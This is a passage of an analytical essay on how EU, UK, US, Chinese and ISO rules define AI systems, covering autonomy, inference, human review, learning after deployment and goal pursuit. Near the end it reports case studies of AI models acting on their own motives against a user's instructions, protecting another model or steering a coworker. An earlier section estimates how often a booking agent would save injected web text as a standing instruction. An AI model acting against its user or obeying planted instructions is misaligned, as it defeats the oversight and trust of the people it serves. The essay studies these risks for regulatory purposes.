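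Read literally, this test makes a pocket calculator autonomous. Someone types 17 × 23 and the calculator shows 391, a number nobody gave it. A crane that moves only when its driver moves a lever would fail it, but hardly any software works like that, so the test excludes very little in practice. The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition and asks for a "reasonable degree of independence", without explaining how much is reasonable.

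The guidelines are also unclear about whether autonomy is a separate condition. In one paragraph, autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its surroundings and doesn't depend on the technique used. In another, a system's capacity to infer is "key to bring about its autonomy", and the guidelines identify that capacity mainly by technique. If the second paragraph is right, the calculator isn't autonomous, because it doesn't infer anything, but then the autonomy element adds nothing to the inference element.

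The Commission's account of output types is similarly confused. It ranks predictions, content, recommendations and decisions by how much human involvement they need, and says predictions need the least. But it then describes a decision as the product of a fully automated process with no human intervention, which would seem to need even less. Perhaps the ranking is about producing an output, while the description of decisions is about acting on one. That reading fits the Commission's example of a recruitment system, whose output is a recommendation if a person will evaluate it and a decision if the employer applies it automatically, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

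### Inference does most of the sorting

Nearly every system meets the autonomy condition, so AI is distinguished from other software mainly by inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". It recognises two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have written down.

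The Commission considers both the building and the use of a system, and accepts that an element of the definition may be present in only one of these phases. A system can therefore count as AI without learning or reasoning in some special way while people use it. For example, a spam filter that learned from labelled emails during training counts as AI even if its weights never change again. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

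None of the seven elements concerns determinism. The guidelines mention different results from the same inputs only to describe a system that has learned something new in use, and the definition does not require a system to learn in use.

The Commission's examples show that determinism matters little to whether a system counts as AI. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Such a program might apply a few hundred rules collected from doctors to a patient's symptoms, one after another, until it reaches a conclusion. The same symptoms will normally produce the same diagnosis.

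A chess program that uses the minimax method does not count. Minimax looks ahead at each possible move, assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose move A allows replies that leave the program with a score of 3 or −5, while move B allows replies that leave it with 1 or 0. The worst case is −5 for A and 0 for B, so the program plays B. It will play B every time that position occurs.

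Both programs are deterministic, yet the guidelines put them on opposite sides of the line. Random programs fall on both sides too.

| | AI system under the guidelines | Not an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | Early medical expert system; trained spam filter | Minimax chess program |
| Output may vary | Language model that draws tokens at random | Trial-and-error search that follows fixed rules and makes random guesses |

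The last entry applies the guidelines to a case that is not among their examples. The Commission excludes "classical heuristics", rough problem-solving methods that include trial and error, and its reasoning does not depend on whether the trials are random.

Under the definition, copies A and B of the travel-booking agent, which differ only in how they choose their seeds, are therefore both AI systems. This avoids the worst weakness of the output test, because the developer gains nothing by making one of them repeatable.

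### Inconsistent examples

The line between the expert system and the chess program is hard to defend. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI, and minimax is a search method. The chess program's scoring formula encodes a chess expert's knowledge, much as the medical expert system's rules encode a doctor's. The guidelines say that classical heuristics apply predefined rules and may lack adaptability, but the expert system also applies predefined rules, and a system need not be adaptable to count as AI.

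It is also hard to tell which machine learning systems count as AI. Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions does, but the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It isn't clear whether this excludes regression itself or only software that makes it run faster.

That ambiguity matters for credit scoring. Logistic regression turns an applicant's details into a probability of default, p, in two steps. For example:

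z = (missed payments) − 0.5 × (years in current job) − 1

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

An applicant with three missed payments and two years in the job gets z = 1 and p = 0.73. Training adjusts the multipliers until the formula fits a set of past loans. This is supervised learning, the first kind of machine learning the guidelines describe.

The Commission excludes such models because, it says, they do not go beyond "basic data processing". But its definition of basic data processing requires that a system involve no learning "at any stage of the system lifecycle". A regression model learns when its developer fits it to data, so it can't meet that definition.

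Elsewhere the guidelines draw the line by performance. A machine-learning model that predicts traffic on a satellite network, so that the operator can allocate bandwidth, is outside the definition because it performs about as well as established methods. A model that predicts electricity consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and customers' habits also forecasts demand from data, but it falls inside the definition because it finds complex correlations and so predicts more accurately. The guidelines also exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning.

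This exclusion makes sense for a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, which is one of the Commission's examples. But performance is an odd criterion for deciding which systems are risky enough to regulate. A lender whose complicated model predicts no better than a simple one might escape the Act, while a competitor with a more accurate model would have to comply.

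The Commission adds that long use of a technique may indicate that it is only basic data processing. This could become a problem, since today's language models will eventually have been in use for many years too.

The guidelines name early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a "prominent example" of AI, then refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules. The two statements are compatible, because some expert systems could qualify as AI and others not, but a manufacturer has no criterion for telling them apart.

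Even a consistent version of the inference test would classify some programs by how their rules were made instead of by what they do. Suppose a credit manager writes twenty if-then rules for granting loans. At another bank, a learning program derives the same twenty rules from 10,000 past loans, and an engineer copies them into the bank's software. The two banks would treat every applicant identically. Under the wording of recital 12, only the second bank has an AI system, because its rules were not defined solely by people.

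A defender can reply that the way a system was built is usually good evidence of its risk. Learned rules may rest on patterns that nobody has thought about, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, whereas the credit manager at least had to write each rule down. An inspector can also check how a system was built if the developer kept records, but may be unable to tell from the finished program alone.

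The Commission does not claim to have settled these cases. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Amendments and pending cases

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, they adopted the amendments on 8 July, with effect from 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows changes to several definitions but none to Article 3(1), which defines an AI system. According to a European Parliament summary, the amendments also postponed duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to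 2 December 2027, and duties on those built into products as safety components to 2 August 2028.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identifies two cases as the first before an EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both come from the Sofia District Court and rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

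In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a mobile phone company is suing a customer over automatically generated invoices. None of the 17 questions published in the Official Journal of the EU is about the definition of an AI system. The judges might still have to consider that definition, because a program that only multiplies minutes by a tariff looks like basic data processing rather than AI.

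The second case is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare evidence. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data that the expert enters. The software would easily meet the Act's autonomy condition, since entering data by hand doesn't count against it. Whether it infers depends on how its developer built it. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Sofia court asks whether "high-risk AI system" covers a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". That wording combines two things that the Act separates, so an answer could clarify the definition. But the EU judges could also decide the question based on how the Sofia court uses the software, without discussing what AI is.

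### Decisions made "solely" by machines

EU data protection law uses a much stricter test of human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

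The AI Act excludes a system only if people do everything, but Article 22 of the GDPR, on its face, applies only when no person takes part in the decision. An organisation could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result.

The Court of Justice of the EU made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

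If that answer had been enough, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of an automated decision, because it would not have counted as having made one. The bank could not have explained the score either, because a bank generally doesn't have the information needed to do so.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether the bank grants credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer with too low a score "in almost all cases". It held that a narrower reading could let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the calculation from the formal decision. The court also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

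None of the conditions in the judgment depends on how a score is calculated or whether the same data would always produce the same score, so they would apply equally to a score from a fixed formula and one from a model that makes random draws.

The ruling is awkward for inspectors because classifying the software requires investigating the customers who use it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a factual finding about the banks turns the score into a decision. Suppose one bank rejects 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, while another reads their files and rejects 600. Even if SCHUFA sent both banks the same scores, calculating them could be a decision for the first bank's applicants but only preparation for the second's. The court gave no percentage at which preparation becomes a decision.

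Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations on a final text come next. The existing article applies until those negotiations end.

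### When a person's presence lowers risk

Tests of human involvement are based on the assumption that a system is safer with a person in the loop, which is true only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. The assumption is reasonable, because a person can notice something the designers never considered, and someone who has to sign a refusal may hesitate if it is obviously unfair.

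Let e be the share of the model's results that are wrong. A clerk reviews them all, overturns a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share w of the correct ones. The final share of wrong results is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose that the credit-scoring model gets 50 of every 1,000 applications wrong, so e = 0.05.

| Clerk | Wrong results overturned (c) | Correct results overturned (w) | Final errors per 1,000 |
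|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 60% | 1% | About 30 |
| Overconfident | 40% | 4% | 68 |

The second clerk shows automation bias, the familiar tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In its extreme form, this bias makes review worthless. The overconfident clerk's problem is easier to overlook. This clerk catches 20 of the 50 mistakes but also spoils 38 correct results.

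The clerk reduces errors only if

c/w > (1 − e)/e

When the model is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces errors only if the clerk is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the figure rises to 99. A rule that requires human review can therefore become less useful, or even harmful, as models improve, unless the reviewers improve too.

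The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. Wrongly refusing someone a mortgage may do more harm than wrongly granting a small overdraft, and a lender might accept more errors overall to avoid some of the worst ones. The calculation also leaves out the value of having someone who must answer for the result.

A clerk's knowledge matters as much as their effort. OQ complained that some of SCHUFA's data about her was false. A bank employee who sees only the score can't detect a false entry behind it, however conscientious they are, but an employee with the full file might. Article 22 handles this sensibly by pairing the human intervention it guarantees with the applicant's right to give their side. An applicant who says "that debt belongs to my brother" gives the reviewer information that neither the model nor a clerk at the approval stage had.

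The Sofia court's questions about expert evidence show how little human involvement there can be. The court asks whether it is enough that the expert checked the software's result against professional experience or changed its default settings to suit the facts, and whether the expert must account for every calculation the algorithm made. EU Law Radar suggests applying the reasoning in SCHUFA, which would turn on how strongly the court relies on the output, and in its view a person's signature on the report would then prove very little.

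### Bad oversight or a bad test

Defenders of the human involvement test can reply that careless clerks are a failure of oversight rather than of the test. If a lender's employees approve everything, its system operates without meaningful human involvement, and the test should be applied that way. The remedy is to define involvement properly and enforce the definition, which is roughly what the court did in SCHUFA.

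The reply is right about the concept. Adding the second clerk would not change the result of a test that counts real influence over the outcome. The reply also explains why the AI Act's low bar is more reasonable than the pocket calculator example suggests. A lender can't leave the Act's scope by hiring someone to press "approve", because a system that produces its own output already has enough independence to qualify. The degree of human supervision then matters for safeguards, and the Commission says that providers should consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight.

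But the reply makes the test expensive to apply. Someone who wants to know whether the clerk has real influence needs to find out:

- whether the clerk sees the applicant's details or only the score;
- how long the clerk spends on each case, and how that time compares with what the file requires;
- whether the clerk may overrule the model, and what happens to clerks who do;
- how often the clerk overrules it, and how often the clerk was right.

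The last item is the hardest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are wrong and the clerk overturns 10. Errors fall to 40 if all ten were wrong, but rise to 60 if all ten were correct. The rate of disagreement is 1% either way, so it doesn't measure the quality of the review. A very low rate is also ambiguous, because a careful clerk would seldom disagree with a very good model. The finding that banks follow SCHUFA's scores in almost all cases therefore doesn't prove that their employees were inattentive.

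An inspector could get better evidence by planting mistakes. Suppose the inspector slips 20 applications with deliberately wrong scores into the clerk's ordinary work, and the clerk approves all 20. A clerk who caught 14% of errors would have only about a 5% chance of missing all 20, so the inspector can be fairly confident that this clerk catches a smaller share. The inspector should also mix in similar applications with correct scores, to find out how many of those the clerk overturns.

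This would be much harder to evade than a comparison of two outputs, but a lender that expects an inspection could still give its clerks more time that week. Clerks who know that somebody plants errors may also become more alert, which would improve oversight but make the inspection misleading.

### The example systems under EU law

| System | Independent of people? | Infers? | AI system under the Act? |
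|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Yes, after the button press | No | No |
| Air-defence gun | Yes, once switched to automatic | No, if people wrote all its rules | No, and the Act exempts purely military systems anyway |
| Credit-scoring model | Yes, although a clerk approves each score | Yes, if it learned from data | Probably, but in doubt if it is a simple regression |
| Travel-booking agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

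All four systems meet the AI Act's autonomy element, which confirms that this element does little to determine what counts as AI. The output test and the Act give the same result for the gun and the travel-booking agent, but they differ on the credit-scoring model, which always gives the same output for the same input but may well be AI under the Act.

The clerk who approves the scores does not affect the model's status under the AI Act, but may determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the lender refuses almost everyone with a low score, calculating the score is an automated decision, and the lender needs one of the article's exceptions. If the clerk reads each file and often reaches a different conclusion, the article may not apply. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a lender may have to assess the same model under both laws.

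The AI Act covers the travel-booking agent whatever seed or temperature its developer chooses. It would still cover the agent if the company made the user approve each payment, although that change would remove much of the danger. The approval step matters more under Article 22. When the agent buys a ticket without asking for approval, it arguably makes a decision with legal effects, since the user now owes the airline money, but the user's request could amount to explicit consent. If the user sees the fare and chooses whether to pay, the decision is no longer solely automated, provided the user considers the purchase rather than approving whatever appears.

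## Learning after deployment as the test

A regulator approves the version of a product that it tested. If the product then changes itself, the test results no longer describe it. Some regulators and engineers therefore look at whether a system keeps learning after deployment, because each customer may end up with a system that nobody examined. Human involvement doesn't remove this worry, since a clerk could review every score a model produces and never notice that the scoring has shifted since last month.

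Suppose a bedside monitor stores a figure s for a patient's usual heart rate, starting at 100 beats a minute. It sounds an alarm when a reading x exceeds s + 15, and after each reading it updates the stored figure:

s_next = 0.9s + 0.1x

If the patient's heart rate jumps to 120 and stays there, the alarm sounds for the first three readings. By the fourth, s has risen to 105.4, so the alarm needs a reading above 120.4 and stays silent, even though the patient's heart is still racing. A regulator who tested a new monitor with a single reading of 120 would hear the alarm and miss this failure.

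The monitor makes no random draws, so an inspector who resets it before each reading would classify it as automated under the output test and miss the fault.

### Britain's two characteristics

The UK government gave the property a prominent place in its 2023 white paper, which defined AI by adaptivity and autonomy. It chose these two characteristics because adaptivity makes it hard to explain the logic behind a system's results, and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for them. This is close to what Schuett recommended, since it defines AI by the properties that create problems for regulators rather than by a list of techniques.

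But the white paper uses "adaptivity" more broadly than the argument about approval requires. The term covers systems trained "once or continually", so a model with frozen weights can meet the definition. One of the paper's examples is an image generator that counts as adaptive because it learned from large amounts of online content. Another is a customer service chatbot, which might also become more personalised as it gains experience.

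The broad usage makes sense for the problem the white paper was meant to address. The heart monitor changes constantly but can be explained with one line of arithmetic, while a frozen neural network may be impossible to explain. Difficulty of explanation comes mostly from how developers build a system, and the approval problem comes from what happens to the system afterwards. If a definition covers both problems, a regulator can't use it to tell which one a system poses.

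The white paper didn't need that precision, because it left existing regulators to apply general principles according to how a system is used. They would regulate a system that looks for superficial scratches on machinery more lightly than one that helps diagnose patients.

### Two meanings of "locked"

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, tried to separate medical software that learns in use from software that doesn't. A footnote defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and "does not change with use". The main text repeats only the first condition.

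The footnote joins two properties, though a system can have either without the other. In the earlier notation, y = f(x, s, r), a system that gives the same result each time has no random draw r, and a system that does not change with use keeps the state s it had when the manufacturer shipped the device.

| | Doesn't change with use | Changes with use |
|---|---|---|
| No random draw | Credit-scoring model with frozen weights | Heart monitor that updates its baseline |
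| Random draw | Language model with frozen weights and a fresh seed for each request | The same language model, retrained every night on its users' conversations |

Only the credit-scoring model is locked under the footnote. The language model with frozen weights is not locked, because its sampler varies the output. It is not adaptive either, because the paper uses that term for algorithms that change their behaviour through a defined learning process, and this model has learned nothing since its release. The gap between the two categories mattered little in 2019, when the FDA's examples of locked algorithms were look-up tables, decision trees and classifiers, but it matters more for medical software built on models that choose words by random sampling.

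China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, also links learning after deployment with nondeterminism. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it doesn't allow devices to learn while in use, and it expects a locked algorithm to give identical results for identical inputs. If a manufacturer retrains a model on new data and its performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the registered version, the regulator treats the update as major and requires a new submission.

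That criterion depends heavily on the size of the test. Suppose retraining lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 88%. If the manufacturer tests each version on a different group of 200 patients, chance could easily produce that two-point gap. With 10,000 patients in each group, the same gap would be clearly significant. Without a minimum test size, a manufacturer could keep an update "minor" by testing it on too few patients.

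### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has since moved from classifying devices to approving planned changes. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three-part plan the agency set out in December 2024. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan along with the device. A 2022 US statute then lets the manufacturer make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

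The FDA illustrated this in the 2024 text with hypothetical software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within an agreed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer collects new data, keeps the test cases away from the model's developers, retrains the model and checks the results. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. If it passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and monitors the device in use.

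The guidance calls for comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If the original software detected 90% of emergencies and each update could lose one percentage point against its predecessor, ten acceptable updates could lower detection to 80%.

Improvements can also fall outside a plan. In the same example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but must evaluate the results against a different reference standard from the one it declared. That also requires a new application, because the approval covers the evaluation method as well as the change.

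The guidance applies whether software makes the changes automatically or a person takes part. Manufacturers should state which applies, how often they expect to update, and whether the changes will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests limiting what the software may alter. The FDA treats locking as a matter of frequency, describing a device that changes once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'".

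Few devices yet learn by themselves. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing changes to medical AI, reports that more than 1,500 devices using machine learning had received US authorisation by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock them afterwards. Plans are still useful for locked devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a locked device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on patients whose data were not used to train it, and do no worse than the previous version in any subgroup.

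The statute isn't limited to AI either. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices generally. A pump with a redesigned valve also differs from the one the regulator tested, though the change involves no learning.

### The dispute over "self-evolving" machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation uses learning as one criterion for deciding which machinery an independent body must assess. According to a European Parliament summary, six categories need this assessment. Two concern safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches": safety components sold separately, and machines with such systems built in.

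The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. For example, a camera system might stop a metal press when it detects a hand, using a neural network that was trained in the factory and whose weights never change afterwards. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification, argues that such a system counts as self-evolving because its behaviour evolved during training and it can respond to patterns it has never encountered. On this reading, nearly every machine-learning safety component would need an independent assessment.

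The wording favours a narrower reading. The category already requires machine learning, so if all machine learning were self-evolving, the extra words would be redundant. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolution as separate properties, and the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* illustrates the category with an industrial algorithm that continuously updates. A passage quoted by IBF Solutions requires manufacturers to consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, so the evolution it describes comes after the sale.

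Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the rule better. If the camera's frozen network fails to recognise a gloved hand, the machine can crush the hand on its first day of use, and an independent examiner might find that fault. The drafters could have covered the camera by writing "machine learning" and leaving out "self-evolving". Under the current text, the camera's manufacturer has a good argument that the category doesn't apply. Intertek has a commercial interest in concluding that it does.

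The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The July 2026 amendments changed how it relates to the AI Act but did not define the disputed term. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

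### Learning as one factor among several

Other EU rules give continued learning a smaller role. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm from defective products, lists a product's ability to keep learning after sale among the circumstances a court must consider when deciding whether the product was defective, but a product that doesn't learn after sale can be defective too. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control.

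In the AI Act, adaptiveness is optional, so learning in use doesn't decide whether a system is AI. It matters more once a system is in scope. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider specified and documented the change during the original assessment. This resembles the American plan, but the Act doesn't say how detailed the provider's description of the change must be.

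The 2026 amendments also use learning to classify the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Each organisation applying to do this work must state which technologies it is competent to examine. Systems that "learn from their environment" have their own code, while AI agents have a different one under emerging technologies. This is a sensible use of learning as a criterion, because testing a system that changes takes different skills from testing a fixed one.

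### Harm from a model that never learns

A frozen model can do harm from its first day, as the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020 did. Supporters of the learning test can answer that a proper approval process would have caught the problem, and that their test concerns what happens after approval. That answer holds for medical devices, which need authorisation before sale. But much software needs no such approval, so a law that covered only systems that learn in use would leave a harmful frozen one unexamined before and after release.

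Learning after deployment is therefore a reason to examine a system again. It can't decide which systems need examining in the first place.

The conditions in which a frozen model is used can also change. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, so half its warnings are right. If the hospital starts to screen a healthier population, in which 20 of every 1,000 are sick, the same model flags 18 sick patients and 98 healthy ones. Fewer than one in six of its warnings are then right, and staff may start to ignore them.

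Nothing inside the model has changed, so a test based on learning wouldn't detect a problem. Incident reports may not reveal one either. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, which isn't a reportable event. Retraining might restore the model's usefulness, but a law that imposed heavy duties only on models that change would give the manufacturer a reason to leave the outdated model unchanged. Change control plans reduce that problem by settling in advance how the manufacturer may respond, and the FDA mentions data drift as a possible trigger for retraining.

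### New behaviour from fixed weights

The travel-booking agent can change its behaviour even if nobody touches its weights. Its state has several parts: the weights w, the notes it has stored m, and the tools it can use t. Its output is

y = f(x, w, m, t, r)

so a change in m or t can alter what it does with the same request. Suppose a customer tells the agent in March that it needn't ask before buying a cheap ticket, and it saves this as a note. In June it buys a non-refundable fare without asking. If the company connects it to a hotel website in July, it can spend money in a way that no earlier test covered.

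Within a single task, an agent responds to its own earlier steps. If it stores notes, those steps can also affect later tasks, and mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the agent reads 20 web pages for each booking, and one page in 1,000 contains text that it wrongly saves as a standing instruction. If pages are independent, the chance of saving at least one bad instruction is about 2% after one booking but 63% after fifty. An inspector who tested a fresh copy would probably miss the fault, even though most long-standing customers' agents would have it.

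A legal definition that refers to changes in a model's parameters would exclude all of this. A test based on the FDA's phrase "does not change with use" would cover it but, read literally, would also cover a word processor that remembers its user's preferred font. A workable definition has to specify which changes matter, for example those that affect what a system may spend, whom it may contact or when it asks for approval.

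### Checking for change

An inspector can look for adaptation by keeping a copy of the system as approved. After some months of use, the inspector gives that copy and the current system the same test cases on the same day. If the answers differ, the system has changed. Running both at once rules out new fares or a new group of patients as the cause. The inspector should test duplicates, because a system that learns in use may learn from the test itself.

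For a system that makes no random draws, one run of each case is enough. Otherwise the inspector must compare how often each copy behaves a certain way. Suppose the old copy of the booking agent buys without asking in 10% of runs and the current one in 15%. The inspector would need nearly 700 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Using the same seeds for both copies can reduce that number, so repeatable output is useful as a condition for testing.

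A digital fingerprint of the weights is quicker to check. It shows whether even one weight has changed, but not whether the agent has learned through its notes alone. The inspector therefore also needs the notes, the list of tools and the company's instructions to the agent. Even then, testing on a fixed set of cases can miss a change that affects a single customer.

The two copies will differ if the system has learned by itself or if an engineer has installed an update, so the inspector needs the release records to find out which happened.

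### Updates by hand

Those records can also help a developer avoid the label. Suppose a lender's model retrains itself every Sunday on the week's repayments and starts using the new weights at once. If the law regulates systems that learn after deployment, the lender can have the software prepare the new weights and wait for an employee to click "install" on Monday morning. The lender may then say that the deployed model is frozen and that a person replaces it every week, even though applicants would get almost the same decisions as before.

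This defeats the purpose of the rule unless the employee tests each version against agreed criteria and rejects those that fail. Such testing removes the danger, which was untested change. Without it, the employee is like the clerk who approves every score. The FDA avoids this loophole by applying its guidance to both manual and automatic changes. The Machinery Regulation is more exposed to it, because a manufacturer that installs each update by hand can argue that its product doesn't evolve by itself.

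### Which of the four systems learn?

| System | What changes in use | Learns after deployment? | Adaptive in the white paper's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | The stored number | No | No |
| Air-defence gun | The ammunition left | No | No |
| Credit-scoring model | Nothing | No | Yes, because it learned from data |
| Travel-booking agent | The conversation, and any notes it keeps | Only through context and notes | Yes |

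The slot machine's stored number changes with every press, so the machine isn't locked under the FDA's footnote. But past results don't change the odds, and the machine learns nothing about its players by moving to the next number in a fixed sequence.

The credit-scoring model would change columns if the lender retrained it every Sunday. For the travel-booking agent, the answer depends on whether the company lets it keep notes between trips, which the output test does not measure. If the company deletes everything after each trip, the agent starts every request in the same state, apart from any new tools. If the agent keeps notes, two customers who began with identical agents may have very different ones a year later.

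The gun counts as non-adaptive in both columns, which is one reason China's 2018 definition excludes it. Its firing limits stay as its designers set them, including any they set wrongly.

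## Pursuit of goals as the test

A system that has stopped learning can still work out for itself how to finish a task. The travel-booking agent does so whenever it compares flights and decides which to buy, even if its company deletes its notes after every trip. Supporters of a goal-based test say this ability separates the agent from the credit-scoring model, which only turns an application into a number.

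"Pursuing a goal" can mean choosing means, setting subgoals or changing the goal itself. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a trip to Lisbon by Thursday for under 300 euros. The agent chooses means when it picks one flight over another. It sets a subgoal if it tries to join a loyalty scheme after working out that members pay less. It changes the goal if it books a train to somewhere nearer because it concludes that the customer flies too much.

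### From choosing a route to choosing a goal

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Pentagon, defined an autonomous system as one that must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. The system chooses how to reach the goals, but people still supply them. The Board expected machines to generate options in the near term, and listed the ability to define goals among those that might arrive in the long term.

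The Board called a system automated if it follows prescriptive rules "that permit no deviations". Despite its resemblance to the output test, this definition concerns departures from the rules, not differences between two runs. The minimax chess program described earlier always plays the same move in the same position, but it finds that move by comparing courses of action, and nobody specified the move in advance.

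The Board's examples are looser than its definition. They include payment-card software that identifies a fraudulent transaction within 10 milliseconds. Software can do that by sorting transactions into two groups, without composing any course of action.

NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a set of definitions from the US standards agency, also defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve goals that an operator or another system has assigned. An operator may steer a robot by remote control, help with its plan during a task, hand it one task at a time, or give it a whole mission and watch. A robot that receives only the mission "search this building" has to set its own subgoals by dividing the work into tasks. NIST rates the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings separately, so crossing an empty car park unaided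 doesn't get the same overall rating as crossing a collapsed building.

The international standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), sets a much stricter test. It defines an autonomous system, as quoted in a glossary entry by the Bavarian research institute bidt, as one that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The entry notes that this contradicts several other definitions. An expert forum of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can reach a predetermined goal independently.

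Few if any products on sale seem to meet the ISO wording. The booking agent, however inventive, works on the trip its customer asked for. A chatbot that moves from poetry to tax advice hasn't modified its domain of use if its developer intended it for both. And a company that monitors its agents is arguably exercising oversight, which alone would disqualify the agents.

By contrast, almost every AI system meets the EU AI Act's autonomy condition, which requires only some independence from human involvement. The Act's definition mentions objectives, but they may be implicit, and a system doesn't have to search for ways to reach them. The booking agent is therefore autonomous under the Act but probably not under the ISO standard.

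The ISO wording also separates autonomy from the absence of control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a draft that builds on the 2022 standard, calls systems governed from outside "heteronomous" and places them on a spectrum from direct control to no external control. A machine that nobody controls can therefore still not be autonomous. The draft nevertheless warns of unwanted consequences when AI systems act without intervention or oversight, so its drafters evidently did not think that only autonomous systems need controls.

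Some experiments suggest that the ISO category may not stay empty. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described AI models pursuing motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Such a model has abandoned the user's goal, but it may be acting on a motive it has had since training, so whether it has changed its goal depends on whose goal counts. If lawmakers used the ISO wording, they would have to settle this, and inspectors would have to show that a system can drop its goal, perhaps before anyone has seen it do so.

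### Harm from competence
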